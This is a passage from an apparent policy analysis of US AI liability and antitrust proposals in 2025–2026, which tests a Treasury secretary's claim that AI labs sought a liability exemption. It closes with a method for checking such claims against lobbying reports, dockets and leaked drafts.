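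Like the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, the RISE Act would protect a merely careless developer that had published certain documents. The Illinois bill covered only catastrophes, while the RISE Act would cover everyday injuries to individual patients or clients, so its protection could be worth more to a lab that sells to hospitals and law firms. No lab is publicly known to have requested or endorsed the RISE Act, and a benefit to labs does not show that they asked for it.

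### The AI LEAD Act: a federal claim for defective AI

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who later opposed an antitrust exemption, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. The US attorney general and the states could also sue.

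For the user who breathed chlorine gas, the biggest change would be that the company could no longer avoid product liability by calling its chatbot a service. He would still have to prove that the chatbot had a defect and that the defect caused his injury. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts, including terms of service, to waive users' rights under it.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection. A federal statute can therefore set national liability rules without giving developers relief. If Congress wanted a single national standard, it could replace state claims with a federal claim like the one in the Act, and plaintiffs would lose far less than if it abolished state claims without replacing them.

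None of the labs has a widely reported position on this bill. OpenAI has an obvious reason to dislike it, since the company's defence in court that ChatGPT is a service would become useless if the bill passed, but that does not show that OpenAI has lobbied against it. Altman's 2023 answers to Hawley are compatible with either supporting or opposing the bill.

### The White House's proposals

In March 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. As IAPP points out, the White House also opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It wanted to keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and doing so would protect many existing legal claims.

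The framework also recommended that states not penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. How much relief this would give depends on how Congress put "penalise" into law. If Congress barred only fines and criminal charges, the families in the nerve agent example could still sue the lab for compensation. If it barred states from "holding developers liable" for such acts, the families would lose their main claim, however careless the lab had been. The framework's warning against "open-ended" liability in child-safety legislation suggests that the White House had private lawsuits in mind, at least on that subject.

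Google had made a similar argument about misuse in its reply to the White House a year earlier. The resemblance may reflect Google's influence, but trade groups and Meta had argued much the same, and officials could have reached the idea on their own. Anthropic, by contrast, opposed overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement.

Not all Republicans agreed with the White House. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft bill in March and said the president had asked her to "take a shot" at one. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care", and that the White House did not directly address her proposal. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) contrasts the draft with the White House's approach because it would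 keep developers liable for defective designs and unreasonably dangerous products. So a bill can override state AI laws at the White House's request and still leave developers open to lawsuits.

A House Democrat later went further, releasing draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

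The table applies the four questions to each proposal and lists what the labs are known to have said about it.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Common-law claims | Private right to sue developers | Compliance as a defence | Labs' recorded positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, September 2026 | Rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation; state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Preserved, according to Cimino | None in Rijo's or Hashim's account | None in Rijo's or Hashim's account | Anthropic wrote it, then called its preemption too broad |
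| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Probably preserved as generally applicable law, but not named | No | Not for developers; evaluators get immunity | OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange in June; Anthropic promises to support or amend bills according to its principles |
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Claims over errors when licensed professionals use AI for clients | Barred in those cases if the developer meets the conditions | No | Yes, unless the developer was reckless or worse | None known |
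| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Only laws that conflict with it; states may protect people more | Mostly preserved | Yes | Not a complete defence | None known |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Burdensome AI laws; penalties on developers for other people's crimes | General laws preserved; claims over misuse depend on the wording | None proposed | None proposed | Google had made a similar argument about misuse; Anthropic opposed preemption without a strong federal law |

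## Was the Treasury secretary right that the labs were asking for a liability exemption?

Scott Bessent was right that a lab had just asked the government for a waiver, but it was an antitrust waiver, which would not have stopped injured people from suing. He probably meant Amodei's request and described it wrongly. OpenAI had sought protection from liability in 2025 and, in April 2026, backed a state bill that offered it. But no public document shows any lab asking for such protection in September 2026, when Bessent said the labs were asking for it.

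### At the hearing and on television

Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, three days after Amodei published his essay. AI was a side issue at the hearing, which was the secretary's annual testimony on the international financial system, according to the congressional news site Legis1. Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked what the Trump administration was doing about AI safety.

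Bracken gives the fullest published account of Bessent's answer. He said his department had been working on safety "nonstop" since Anthropic released its Mythos model. He added that the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". In his view, the best way to guarantee safety was to keep creators "liable for what they build and generate".

When Vargas asked him to say more, Bessent warned against giving the labs "a blank check on liability". He summarised their position as "we would like to all slow down" and then "please give us a waiver on liability", and he urged both houses of Congress not to consider it.

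He repeated the claim in a CNBC interview on September 21, which Pringle (2026) quotes in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He described a lab employee warning of "a 10% chance of an extinction-level event" while the labs said, "Take the liability off of our hands." He said that "last week" the labs had tried to get the government "to give us a liability shield".

The 10% figure apparently came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than that. Bessent was therefore combining one employee's estimate with a request he attributed to the companies, which makes it harder to match his account to any single document. The quoted passages also leave out the interviewer's questions. A transcript like the unofficial one CNBC (2026) published of his August 31 interview would show whether the host had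 just raised antitrust or lawsuits over harm.

Bessent sounded milder in an Axios interview published on October 3. He still thought labs must own their risks, as Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. But he also said the labs were beginning to accept responsibility, according to 新浪财经's *贝森特批评AI风险警告是危言耸听* (2026). In that account, he neither repeated nor withdrew his claim that the labs wanted an exemption.

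### Did he mean the antitrust waiver?

Bessent's second answer would be a fair summary of Amodei's plan with the word "antitrust" added: the labs would like to slow down together, but they want a waiver on *antitrust* liability. Amodei had called for both in the same essay, and he used the word "waiver" himself. No other known request from a lab ties legal relief to a slowdown.

Other people close to the administration were attacking the same essay. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that on the day the essay appeared, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objected to companies demanding their "preferred regulatory framework" before they would slow down. On the day of the hearing, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of calls for an antitrust waiver.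 Bessent's appeal to both houses of Congress is also consistent with a reference to antitrust relief, because the Banks–Schiff antitrust bill was before committees in both.

But Bessent's reasoning makes no sense with the extra word. He was defending the right to sue labs over what they "build and generate", and Amodei's waiver would not have affected those lawsuits. "Blank check" is also an odd description of a waiver that Amodei had called narrow and limited to certain safety conversations.

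Bessent may have had a better objection in mind. If the government approved a joint slowdown and a disaster happened anyway, the labs could say that officials had shared in the decision. That would explain why he told CNBC that the government could not "absolve" the labs and take on the responsibility itself. He also said at the hearing that AI companies can "stop any time they want to" (KTRH, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 2026). This would fit the same objection, because a lab that stops on its own needs no waiver and cannot share the blame with the government.

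The worry about shared blame is a reasonable political argument against Amodei's waiver, but it does not make the waiver a liability exemption. Government involvement sometimes protects a company from injury claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment could escape some design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications. But letting rival engineers compare test results is very different from approving specifications for a chatbot.

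Bessent's briefing notes for the hearing would probably show whether his staff had the essay in mind. Bessent could settle the matter by answering a follow-up question from Vargas in writing.

### Did he mean OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill?

The Illinois bill, SB 3444, fits the half of Bessent's answer that the antitrust waiver does not. It would have protected developers from claims over what their models did, but only in catastrophes, which is consistent with his talk of extinction on CNBC. Bessent later used the phrase "liability shield." Yellow's *OpenAI Lobbies For AI Liability Shield That Triggers Only After 100 Deaths*, which describes the bill's status as of May 27, had used it for OpenAI's position nearly four months earlier.

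OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in mid-May that it did not support the safe harbour. Yellow's headline was therefore out of date by the end of that month, and Bessent's use of the present tense in September was even more out of date. The bill had also stalled by then, and experts had told Fortune as early as April that it was unlikely to pass.

The Illinois safe harbour also differs from the request Bessent described, which came from several labs and was something Congress could grant. Only OpenAI is on record as backing the Illinois bill, Anthropic publicly opposed it, and Congress does not vote on state bills. OpenAI also did not present its support as part of a plan to slow down. On CNBC, Bessent dated the request to the previous week, which rules out April unless he was speaking very loosely.

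The bill may still have influenced Bessent. Someone who remembered the April headlines about OpenAI could easily have assumed in September that a "waiver" meant the same kind of relief. It would take a Treasury briefing that cited the bill to establish that he meant it. A letter or testimony showing that OpenAI revived the request after May would make his claim much stronger, at least for that company.

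### Did he mean preemption or a safe harbour?

Congress could pass a federal law overriding state injury claims, and "liability exemption" would be an accurate name for it. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for "liability protections including preemption", the closest match to Bessent's words in any lab's known requests. But that request was 18 months old by September 2026, and OpenAI had offered the government voluntary cooperation, not a slowdown.

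The labs' June 2026 proposals fit Bessent's description less well, since OpenAI rejected "blanket safe harbors" and Anthropic opposed immunity for companies that follow federal rules. The preemption OpenAI proposed might still weaken some injury claims, but Bessent was describing what the labs had asked for, not the possible effects of their proposals.

The White House itself wanted Congress to override state AI laws, so if Bessent was attacking preemption, he was warning Congress against his own administration's policy. The White House's recommendation on misuse could also, depending on the wording, protect labs from more lawsuits than anything Anthropic had publicly requested.

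Press coverage of Anthropic's draft bill cannot have prompted Bessent's claim, because the bill leaked a month after the hearing. But the company had given some congressional offices a copy before the leak, and an earlier version might have reached them by September 15.

An earlier version would support Bessent's claim only if it differed greatly from the leaked one, which Anthropic says would not affect injury claims. Settling this would require a copy of the draft dated before the hearing, ideally with the email that accompanied it.

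### Did he know of a private request?

Bessent was well placed to hear any request for protection that a company did not want to make in public. E&E News, citing anonymous officials, reported that he had taken on "an outsize role" in creating a White House executive order on AI. According to Bracken, he told the committee that the administration had held safety discussions with AI labs and the financial sector after the July attack on Hugging Face.

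His testimony therefore deserves some weight as a report from a possible witness, but he did not present it as a firsthand account. In the published quotations he mentions no letter, call or meeting, and on CNBC he talked about what labs and an employee had come "out" and said. He dated the labs' attempt to the previous week, when many people were discussing the public essay. If he had been revealing a private approach, he would more naturally have said that the labs had come to the Treasury.

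A private request would also have been surprising. Anthropic would have had to ask Bessent for roughly what its June framework had rejected, and OpenAI would have had to return to an idea it had dropped under criticism four months earlier. Either is possible, since companies sometimes say one thing in public and another to officials. But being unable to disprove a private request doesn't make it likely, because almost any accusation against a company that lobbies is just as hard to disprove.

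A dated letter, email or meeting note would settle the question if it showed that a lab had asked for protection from lawsuits by people its models had injured. A note saying only that the lab "asked for a waiver" would not be specific enough.

### No source and no correction

Bessent does not name a company, document or official as the source of his claim in the quoted remarks, and the Treasury and the White House do not seem to have given a source since. President Trump attacked Amodei in a social media post the same week, saying he was "pretending to be" an angel, but the passages Pringle quotes are about regulation and presidential power, not protection from lawsuits.

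No lab appears to have publicly confirmed, denied or corrected the claim. The closest was a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, on the day of the hearing, though he was not answering Bessent. He said the company did not currently believe an antitrust waiver was necessary, according to Wright, who cites Bloomberg. If Bessent was talking about antitrust, he was therefore wrong to imply that OpenAI was making the same request as Anthropic. Lehane's remark does not address liability to injured users, which Bessent may have meant instead.

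Anthropic's June framework and Amodei's November essay both contradict the idea that the company wanted to escape injury claims, but the framework came out before Bessent spoke and the essay almost eleven weeks after he did.

The labs' silence doesn't mean they were asking for a liability exemption. Consumers sued four of them three days after the hearing, and their lawyers probably then advised them to say less about waivers. Anthropic had another problem, because the president was already attacking its chief executive by name. Still, a short statement distinguishing antitrust from liability for harm would have carried little risk for the company and might have prevented some confusion.

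### How the claim spread

Bracken's article from the day of the hearing is the best record of the claim, but it also made the claim easier to misunderstand. It opens with Bessent urging lawmakers not to "give in" to the labs on liability exemptions, which presumes that the labs had asked for them. Bracken then mentions Amodei's waiver and OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, so a careful reader can see two things Bessent might have meant. But the article never mentions antitrust, so a reader would naturally take the phrase "narrow waiver", a few lines below a quotation about liability exemptions, to mean a waiver of liability.

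The next day, Wright took Bessent's quotation from Bracken and restored the missing context, quoting Amodei's sentence from the words "For antitrust reasons" onward. Wright also wrote that Bessent saw the waiver as a slippery slope towards regulatory capture, in which the labs would shape the rules meant to govern them. But in Bracken's account, Bessent mentioned regulatory capture later in the hearing, while calling for more American open-source models. He may well have thought the same of the waiver, but the published quotations do not show it.

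Both articles mention a second form of relief, which has a basis in a real bill, but neither identifies a separate federal request for protection from injury suits. A reader who concluded that the labs had made two requests to Washington, one on antitrust and one on liability, would be combining an essay about federal policy with a state bill.

After the CNBC interview, the claim matched the documents even less. Pringle wrote that Bessent suggested that "removing the onus on private companies was a mistake", which implies that somebody had proposed removing it. In the same article, Pringle describes Amodei's essay as calling for government support to coordinate safety standards globally and make them legally binding. Binding standards would add to the labs' legal duties, so the essay, as Pringle summarises it, is poor evidence for the "liability shield" claim in the quotation.

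Coverage abroad tended to report Bessent's refusal but omit his accusation. *Bessent, yapay zeka şirketlerine federal sorumluluk kalkanı sağlanmayacağını söyledi* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, reports that AI companies will not get a federal liability shield. That is accurate, since Bessent can speak for the administration's intentions, but most readers will assume that someone requested the shield. KTRH, a Houston radio station, avoided this problem by reporting only his remark that the companies could stop.

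### True of whom, of which relief, and when?

On the public record, Bessent was wrong to say that "these labs" were asking for a "liability exemption" on September 15, 2026, if his words are taken in their ordinary sense. One of them was asking for an antitrust waiver, Google had endorsed an antitrust exemption two months earlier, and OpenAI had previously sought or backed protection from liability. If a private request comes to light, it could show that he was right about the company that made it.

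| Developer | Antitrust relief | Protection from claims over harm | Bessent's claim as of September 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for a waiver on September 12, 2026 | Opposed immunity for complying with federal rules in June 2026 | True only if he meant antitrust |
| OpenAI | Reportedly asked Congress whether a joint slowdown was legal; said it need not wait for an exemption | Asked for "liability protections" in March 2025; backed the Illinois bill in April 2026 and disowned its safe harbour in May | Out of date on harm; doubtful on antitrust |
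| Google | Endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill in July 2026 | Argued in March 2025 that developers should not be responsible for misuse | Partly true on antitrust; no known current request on harm |
| Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | No known request | Meta opposed new liability in 2024; no known request from the other two | No public evidence for it |

Bessent could have stated his objection accurately, and about as briefly, by saying that Anthropic wants an antitrust waiver so that the labs can slow down together, and that Congress should refuse. He would then have had to explain why it would be dangerous for rival labs to discuss safety, and the liability of "creators" for what they build would not have helped him explain that.

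## How can a reader check a claim that a company asked for legal relief?

A reader can check such a claim by finding the document that would exist if it were true and reading the exact request. Law360 reported on October 7, 2026 that AI companies wanted a "broad" antitrust exemption. No public document shows a lab asking for one, although Anthropic asked for a narrower waiver and Google endorsed a bill that goes further than that waiver. Anthropic's federal lobbying reports for the first half of 2026 do not contain the words "antitrust" or "liability", and press lists of OpenAI's lobbying topics for the first quarter include neither subject.

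### Six steps

1. Copy the exact words of the claim from the earliest recording or article that has them. Keep the speaker's words apart from the reporter's. If a headline reads "Official attacks labs' bid for immunity", the official may never have used the word "immunity".

2. Split the claim into who asked, whom they asked, what relief they wanted, and when. "The labs want immunity" leaves most of this open. A claim can also be right about the company and wrong about the year.

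3. Before searching, list the documents that would exist if the claim were true. A lab that wanted a business review letter would have had to write to the Justice Department, while a lab that phoned a senator's aide might have left only a calendar entry. Search for synonyms too. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" about safety collaboration, and a search for "antitrust" would miss that.

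4. Read the operative clause, which is the part that changes somebody's legal position. It usually contains words such as "shall", "may not" or "is not liable". Titles, findings and press releases have no such effect. Senator Banks's press release about his antitrust bill, for instance, omits the joint delays that the bill would allow.

5. Look for evidence the other way, including later evidence. Someone who stopped searching in April 2026 would have found OpenAI backing the Illinois safe harbour and missed its testimony against the same clause in May.

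6. State a verdict, how strong the support is, and the date of the search. A request is *documented* if the company made it in its own words in a primary document, and *reported* if the evidence is a witness or a journalist. It is *inferred* if somebody has worked it out from other facts. If the search turned up nothing, the verdict is *no public record found*.

### Where the US records are

| Record | Where to find it | What it can show | Main weakness |
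|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing video | The committee's website | A witness's exact words | The witness may be improvising |
| Hearing transcript | GovInfo | Prepared testimony and material that members submitted | Often appears months later |
| Answers to written questions | Usually the end of the transcript | A considered answer to a precise question | Exists only if a member asked |
| Agency docket | The federal eRulemaking portal | A company's request, with its name and a date | Limited to the agency's subject |
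| Quarterly lobbying report | The Senate's lobbying disclosure database | Issues, bills and government bodies contacted | Gives no positions |
| State witness slip | The state legislature's website | Which side an organisation took on a bill | Gives no view on single clauses |
| State bill analysis | The state legislature's website | How legislative staff read the bill, and often who supports it | Covers one version of the bill |
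| Securities filing | The SEC's EDGAR database | Legal risks that a company describes to investors | A risk is not a request |
| Court filing | The federal courts' PACER system | Allegations, defences and sometimes internal documents | A complaint gives one side's account |
| Public-records request | The agency that holds the record | Emails, calendars and meeting notes | Slow, and Congress is exempt |

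The video is a better source for a quotation than the transcript, because House rules let speakers correct grammar and typing errors before a committee prints their remarks. A transcript is more useful for the documents that accompany the testimony. One transcript from the House Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust lists articles from *The Economic Times* and *Forbes* that Representative Lou Correa submitted. The articles are now part of an official record of Congress, but no witness has vouched for them.

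After a hearing, members can send witnesses further questions in writing. A precise written question is probably the best way to get a lab to commit itself. A member could ask, "Has your company asked any federal official for protection from claims by people whom its models injure? If so, please give the date, the recipient and the text." That would be much harder to answer vaguely than a question about whether the lab "supports accountability".

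The docket most relevant to antitrust is ATR-2026-0001, which the Justice Department and the FTC opened on February 23, 2026 for their inquiry into collaboration among competitors. The comment period ran until April 24, according to *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026). Abbott works at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and his comment carries a notice that its ideas are not the center's official positions. If a lab employee has filed a comment, a reader should check it for a similar notice.

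The inquiry was about guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explain that it followed the withdrawal of guidelines the agencies had issued in 2000. Neither agency can exempt anyone from the Sherman Act, so a lab that wanted an exemption had little reason to request it there. If labs asked only for guidance in the docket, that is weak evidence that they wanted nothing more from Congress.

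State records can reveal more than federal ones. In Illinois, anyone can file a witness slip that registers an organisation as a proponent or opponent of a bill, or as having no position. California's committee analyses usually list registered supporters and opponents. But a slip applies to the whole bill, so OpenAI could have registered as a proponent of SB 3444 and still maintained, as it later did, that it had been silent on the liability provision.

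A company's securities filing might warn investors that antitrust law could prevent it from cooperating with rivals on safety. The warning would show that the company's lawyers take the risk seriously, which gives the company a motive to seek relief, but it would not show that the company had asked for relief.

The evidence available in court filings depends on the stage of the case. In the class action against four labs over an alleged slowdown agreement, which Huamani covered for the Associated Press, the complaint contains the subscribers' allegations. If the judge lets the case proceed, the labs will have to respond to each allegation by admitting it, denying it, or stating that they don't know whether it is true. Their internal emails may be filed later, although judges often let companies keep such documents sealed.

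Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers the Treasury, the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and the FTC, but not Congress or the president's immediate staff. A request works best if an official can turn it into a search. For example, it could ask for "all emails between the Antitrust Division and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceXAI from September 1 to October 7, 2026 that contain 'waiver', 'exemption' or 'slowdown'". Agencies can withhold confidential business information and internal deliberations, and they often take months to reply.

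### What the 2026 lobbying reports name

Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report each quarter which issues and, as far as practicable, which bills they lobbied on. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists 14 bills, plus the federal budget and an export-control rule. Most of the bills concern export controls, military AI, jobs or children's safety. The report doesn't name either of the Senate's two liability bills, the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, but it has an entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" that is broad enough that it could include them.

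A reader who searches the form for "antitrust" would also miss one entry that might be relevant. Under the annual defence bill, Anthropic lists the reauthorisation of the Defense Production Act, and it may have wanted to preserve the antitrust defence in section 708 of that act. But the act also lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders, and a lab that sells to the military has at least as much reason to care about that power.

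The form lists the House, the Senate, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury as bodies that Anthropic's lobbyists contacted, but not the Justice Department or the FTC. The Treasury entry bears on Bessent's claim about a liability exemption because it shows that the lobbyists contacted his department before he testified. But each section of the form lists issues and government bodies separately, so a reader cannot tell which issue the lobbyists raised with the Treasury.

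OpenAI is less specific. U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), the company's report for the last quarter of 2025, lists "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" under the computer industry and names no bill there. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives much the same topics for OpenAI's first quarter of 2026. Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman*, a profile by a watchdog group, puts OpenAI's spending for that quarter at $1.02 million and adds privacy to the list. Axios may have left out other topics besides privacy, so a press summary is not enough to show that OpenAI's form omits antitrust.

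OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter and Anthropic spent $1.97 million, both company records, according to Quartz (2026). Readers cannot tell from these totals what the companies wanted, because the disclosure form does not divide spending by issue.

Axios also summarised the topics that Meta, Google and Microsoft reported for the first quarter. They included children's online safety, copyright, encryption, chips and tax, but not antitrust or liability for AI.

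Press coverage of Anthropic's second-quarter form includes details that the form does not, so a reader needs to check the original. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists "AI safety standards" among the company's main subjects and reports that its lobbyists met lawmakers and officials. The nearest entry on the form is "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which does not mention safety. The form also records only that a contact took place, which could have been a phone call or an email. Axios' reading is plausible, and its reporters may have known more than the form contains, but the form alone does not show that a meeting about safety standards took place.

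Companies do not have to report every approach to the government. The quarterly form covers the work of registered lobbyists, and an executive who spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying does not have to register. Anthropic's form names seven lobbyists, and Amodei is not one of them. If he phoned a cabinet secretary, the call might not affect the form. The law also does not count a public article as a lobbying contact. Even a complete search of lobbying reports could therefore miss Amodei's September essay, the clearest request for antitrust relief that any lab has made.

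Outside firms file separate reports for their clients. OpenAI paid one, Miller Strategies, in the first quarter, according to the Revolving Door Project, and Anthropic also uses outside firms. A thorough check would include these firms' reports. It would also include the reports for July to September, which were due on October 20, because they cover the weeks around Amodei's essay.

### Why a named bill does not reveal a side

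The federal lobbying disclosure form has no box for whether a company supports or opposes a bill. Anthropic's entry for the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to restrict minors' use of AI companion chatbots, reads "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". This doesn't show whether the company wanted the bill to pass, fail or change, for example by adding an exception.

A lobbying disclosure form can hide which side a company took. In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. If both had reported their work on a form like the federal one, their entries could have been identical. A headline saying that each company "lobbied on a bill to limit AI liability" would have been accurate, but most readers would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic supported the bill.

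Very long bills make the problem worse. Anthropic lobbied on the defence bill in the same quarter in which Representative Latta offered his antitrust exemption, apparently as an amendment to it, and Gold later reported that senators had tried to add one too. These facts do not show that Anthropic lobbied for the exemption, though a reader could easily conclude that it did. The bill also covers military AI and export controls, both of which are in Anthropic's entry, and the entry does not mention competition law. The company may not have known about Latta's amendment, which he offered 12 days before the quarter ended.

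To find out which side a company took, a reader needs a document besides the lobbying report. A letter to the bill's sponsor is best because it usually discusses the bill clause by clause. Witness slips and lists of supporters in the sponsor's press releases are also useful. If none of these exists, the lobbying report supports at most a statement such as "Anthropic reported lobbying on the defence bill".

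### How to judge a leaked draft

A leaked draft can be better evidence than a public letter because it may contain requests that a company would not make openly, but it is also easier to misattribute. A reader can check separately whether the text is genuine, who wrote it, whether the company approved it and who received it, since evidence on one point may not settle the others.

The best evidence that a draft is genuine is confirmation from the company or an office that received it. Two copies from unconnected sources also help. A spokesperson's confirmation mostly settled whether Anthropic's draft bill was genuine.

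File properties can suggest who wrote a draft, but the name in the "author" field may belong to whoever created the template years earlier, and anyone can change that field. If a draft repeats three sentences from a lab's published framework, the lab may have written the draft, or a congressional aide may have copied the sentences. A match with something the lab had not yet published would be much stronger evidence.

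Clauses that help the AI industry can come from outside it. The sponsors of the Banks–Schiff antitrust bill, for example, received input from the Law Reform Institute, which is not an AI lab. Someone who found an early copy of the bill in a senator's office might have guessed that Google or Anthropic wrote it.

A draft may be only partly approved. Anthropic's draft is good evidence of what the company requested, but weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wanted, because he said he had not read it. Its bracketed penalty amounts are also weak evidence, because the drafters had not settled them.

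A leaked draft can also mislead if the covering email is missing, because that email could show whether the company was proposing the text or passing on what the other side was circulating. An old draft can mislead too, if the company had already dropped the clause being reported. A reader should therefore look for a date, a version number and the message that came with the file before treating a draft as a request.

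### A full example: did AI companies seek a "broad" exemption?

According to the public summary of Law360's October 7 article, AI companies had approached "both Congress and federal regulators" about a "broad exemption from antitrust liability" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In the headline, the "Trump Admin" calls the bid "moat-digging". Law360 charges for its articles, so many people who repeat the claim have probably seen only the headline and the summary.

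The word "broad" is outside quotation marks, so it is presumably the reporter's or an editor's. The summary presents only "moat-digging" as an official's own phrase. It does not name the official, the companies or any document, and no other outlet seems to have reported the phrase.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is an obvious candidate for the official, because he had made a similar argument three weeks earlier. In remarks at Georgetown University on September 15, reported by Reuters in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), Ferguson said he would be alarmed if companies were asking at the same time for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption". He continued, "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." That is close to a definition of moat-digging, but many critics of large companies use the same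 metaphor, so the shared idea is not enough to attribute the quotation to him.

Ferguson's remarks are also weaker evidence of a broad request than they first appear. He began with "if", then spoke as though the request were a fact. Godoy reports that he called his view a personal opinion, noted that the president sets AI policy, and did not directly name Anthropic. In the published quotations, he cites no letter or meeting and never calls the exemption broad. Amodei's essay had appeared three days earlier, so Ferguson could have made the comment without private information.

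Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* covered the same event and added that the companies sought exemptions "so they can agree to AI development limits". This purpose may be a reasonable reading of Amodei's plan, but it does not appear in the remarks Godoy quotes.

The descriptions changed considerably within 25 days.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Who was asking | Relief |
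|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's chief executive | A "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations |
| September 15 | Ferguson, quoted by Godoy | "Companies" | "An antitrust exemption" |
| September 15 | Godoy, describing the essay | Anthropic's chief executive | An exemption from the usual bans on competitors working together |
| September 15 | Law360 | AI companies | "Antitrust exemptions" that allow agreed limits on development |
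| October 7 | Hanley and Rao | "Big AI" | "An antitrust exemption" |
| October 7 | Law360 | AI companies | A "broad exemption" |

People may have kept redescribing Amodei's request and dropped his qualifications, in which case the later articles add almost no evidence, however many there are. Alternatively, the companies may have made new and larger requests between the middle of September and October 7. Law360 said they approached regulators as well as Congress, which slightly favours the second explanation because Amodei's essay was addressed to neither in particular.

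New requests would probably have produced a letter to the FTC or the Justice Department, draft legislation, or a note of a meeting. No such document is public. On September 17, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to the summary of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This suggests that the labs had not given enforcers a detailed proposal by then, though they could have done so in the next three weeks. The official's remark also shows that not everyone in the government shared Ferguson's view then, so a headline about what the "Trump Admin" thinks may reflect only one person's opinion.

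Some known documents contain requests for more than Amodei's waiver. The strongest is Google's endorsement of the Banks–Schiff bill. A reader could fairly call that bill broad, because it covers every stage of a model's life and never expires, or narrow, because the labs would have to prove that their exclusive purpose was to reduce a listed risk.

"Narrow" deserves as much suspicion as "broad", because Amodei used it to describe his own request and published no legal text showing how narrow the waiver would be. Both adjectives are less useful than facts about which conduct the relief would cover, which plaintiffs it would stop and how long it would last. The public part of Amodei's request covers conversations but doesn't specify the plaintiffs or the duration.

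There is also evidence against a united campaign. OpenAI said publicly in September that it could go ahead without a waiver. It could still have approached the government later, but it is risky to assume that "AI companies" in Law360's summary includes OpenAI.

| Part of the claim | Verdict as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI company asked for antitrust relief | Documented for Anthropic |
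| Companies approached Congress | Reported for OpenAI, as a question about legality; Google's support for a bill is documented |
| Companies approached federal regulators in 2026 | Reported by Law360; no public document found |
| They wanted to be able to slow down together | Documented as Anthropic's aim; inferred for the others |
| They asked for a "broad" exemption | Reported by Law360; no public document found |

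Law360 specialises in legal news, and its reporter may have spoken to people who saw a request, so its report is some evidence that one was made. An accurate sentence would be: "Law360 reported that AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption, but the only request that a lab has published is Anthropic's, for a narrow waiver." To find support for a stronger claim, a reader can first get the full article and see whether it names the official and the companies, then file a public-records request with the FTC and the Justice Department for records from September and early October.

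### What a failed search can show

A failed search is stronger evidence that a lab made no request when such requests usually leave a public record. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a lab made a particular request, and that only 30% of requests leave a public record. In 100 such cases, there would be 50 requests, of which a search would find 15 and miss 35. The search would also find nothing in the 50 cases with no request. After a failed search, the probability that the lab had asked would therefore be 35 in 85, or about 41%.

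If 90% of requests leave a record, the same calculation gives 5 in 55, or about 9%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. A formal comment to an agency almost always leaves a record, so failing to find one in the docket is good evidence that the company did not file one. A conversation at a dinner seldom leaves a public record, so a failed search barely changes the odds that it took place.

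Private meetings are the largest gap in the public record. Executives can talk to legislators without producing a document, and even if there is a calendar entry, it usually gives a name and a time but not the subject.

Transcripts and replies to public-records requests can also take months to appear, and internal emails may come out only if a lawsuit gets far enough. A good conclusion therefore includes the date and the places searched, such as "no public record found in the docket or in Anthropic's lobbying reports for the first half of 2026". Those records could not support the broader claim that Anthropic never asked.
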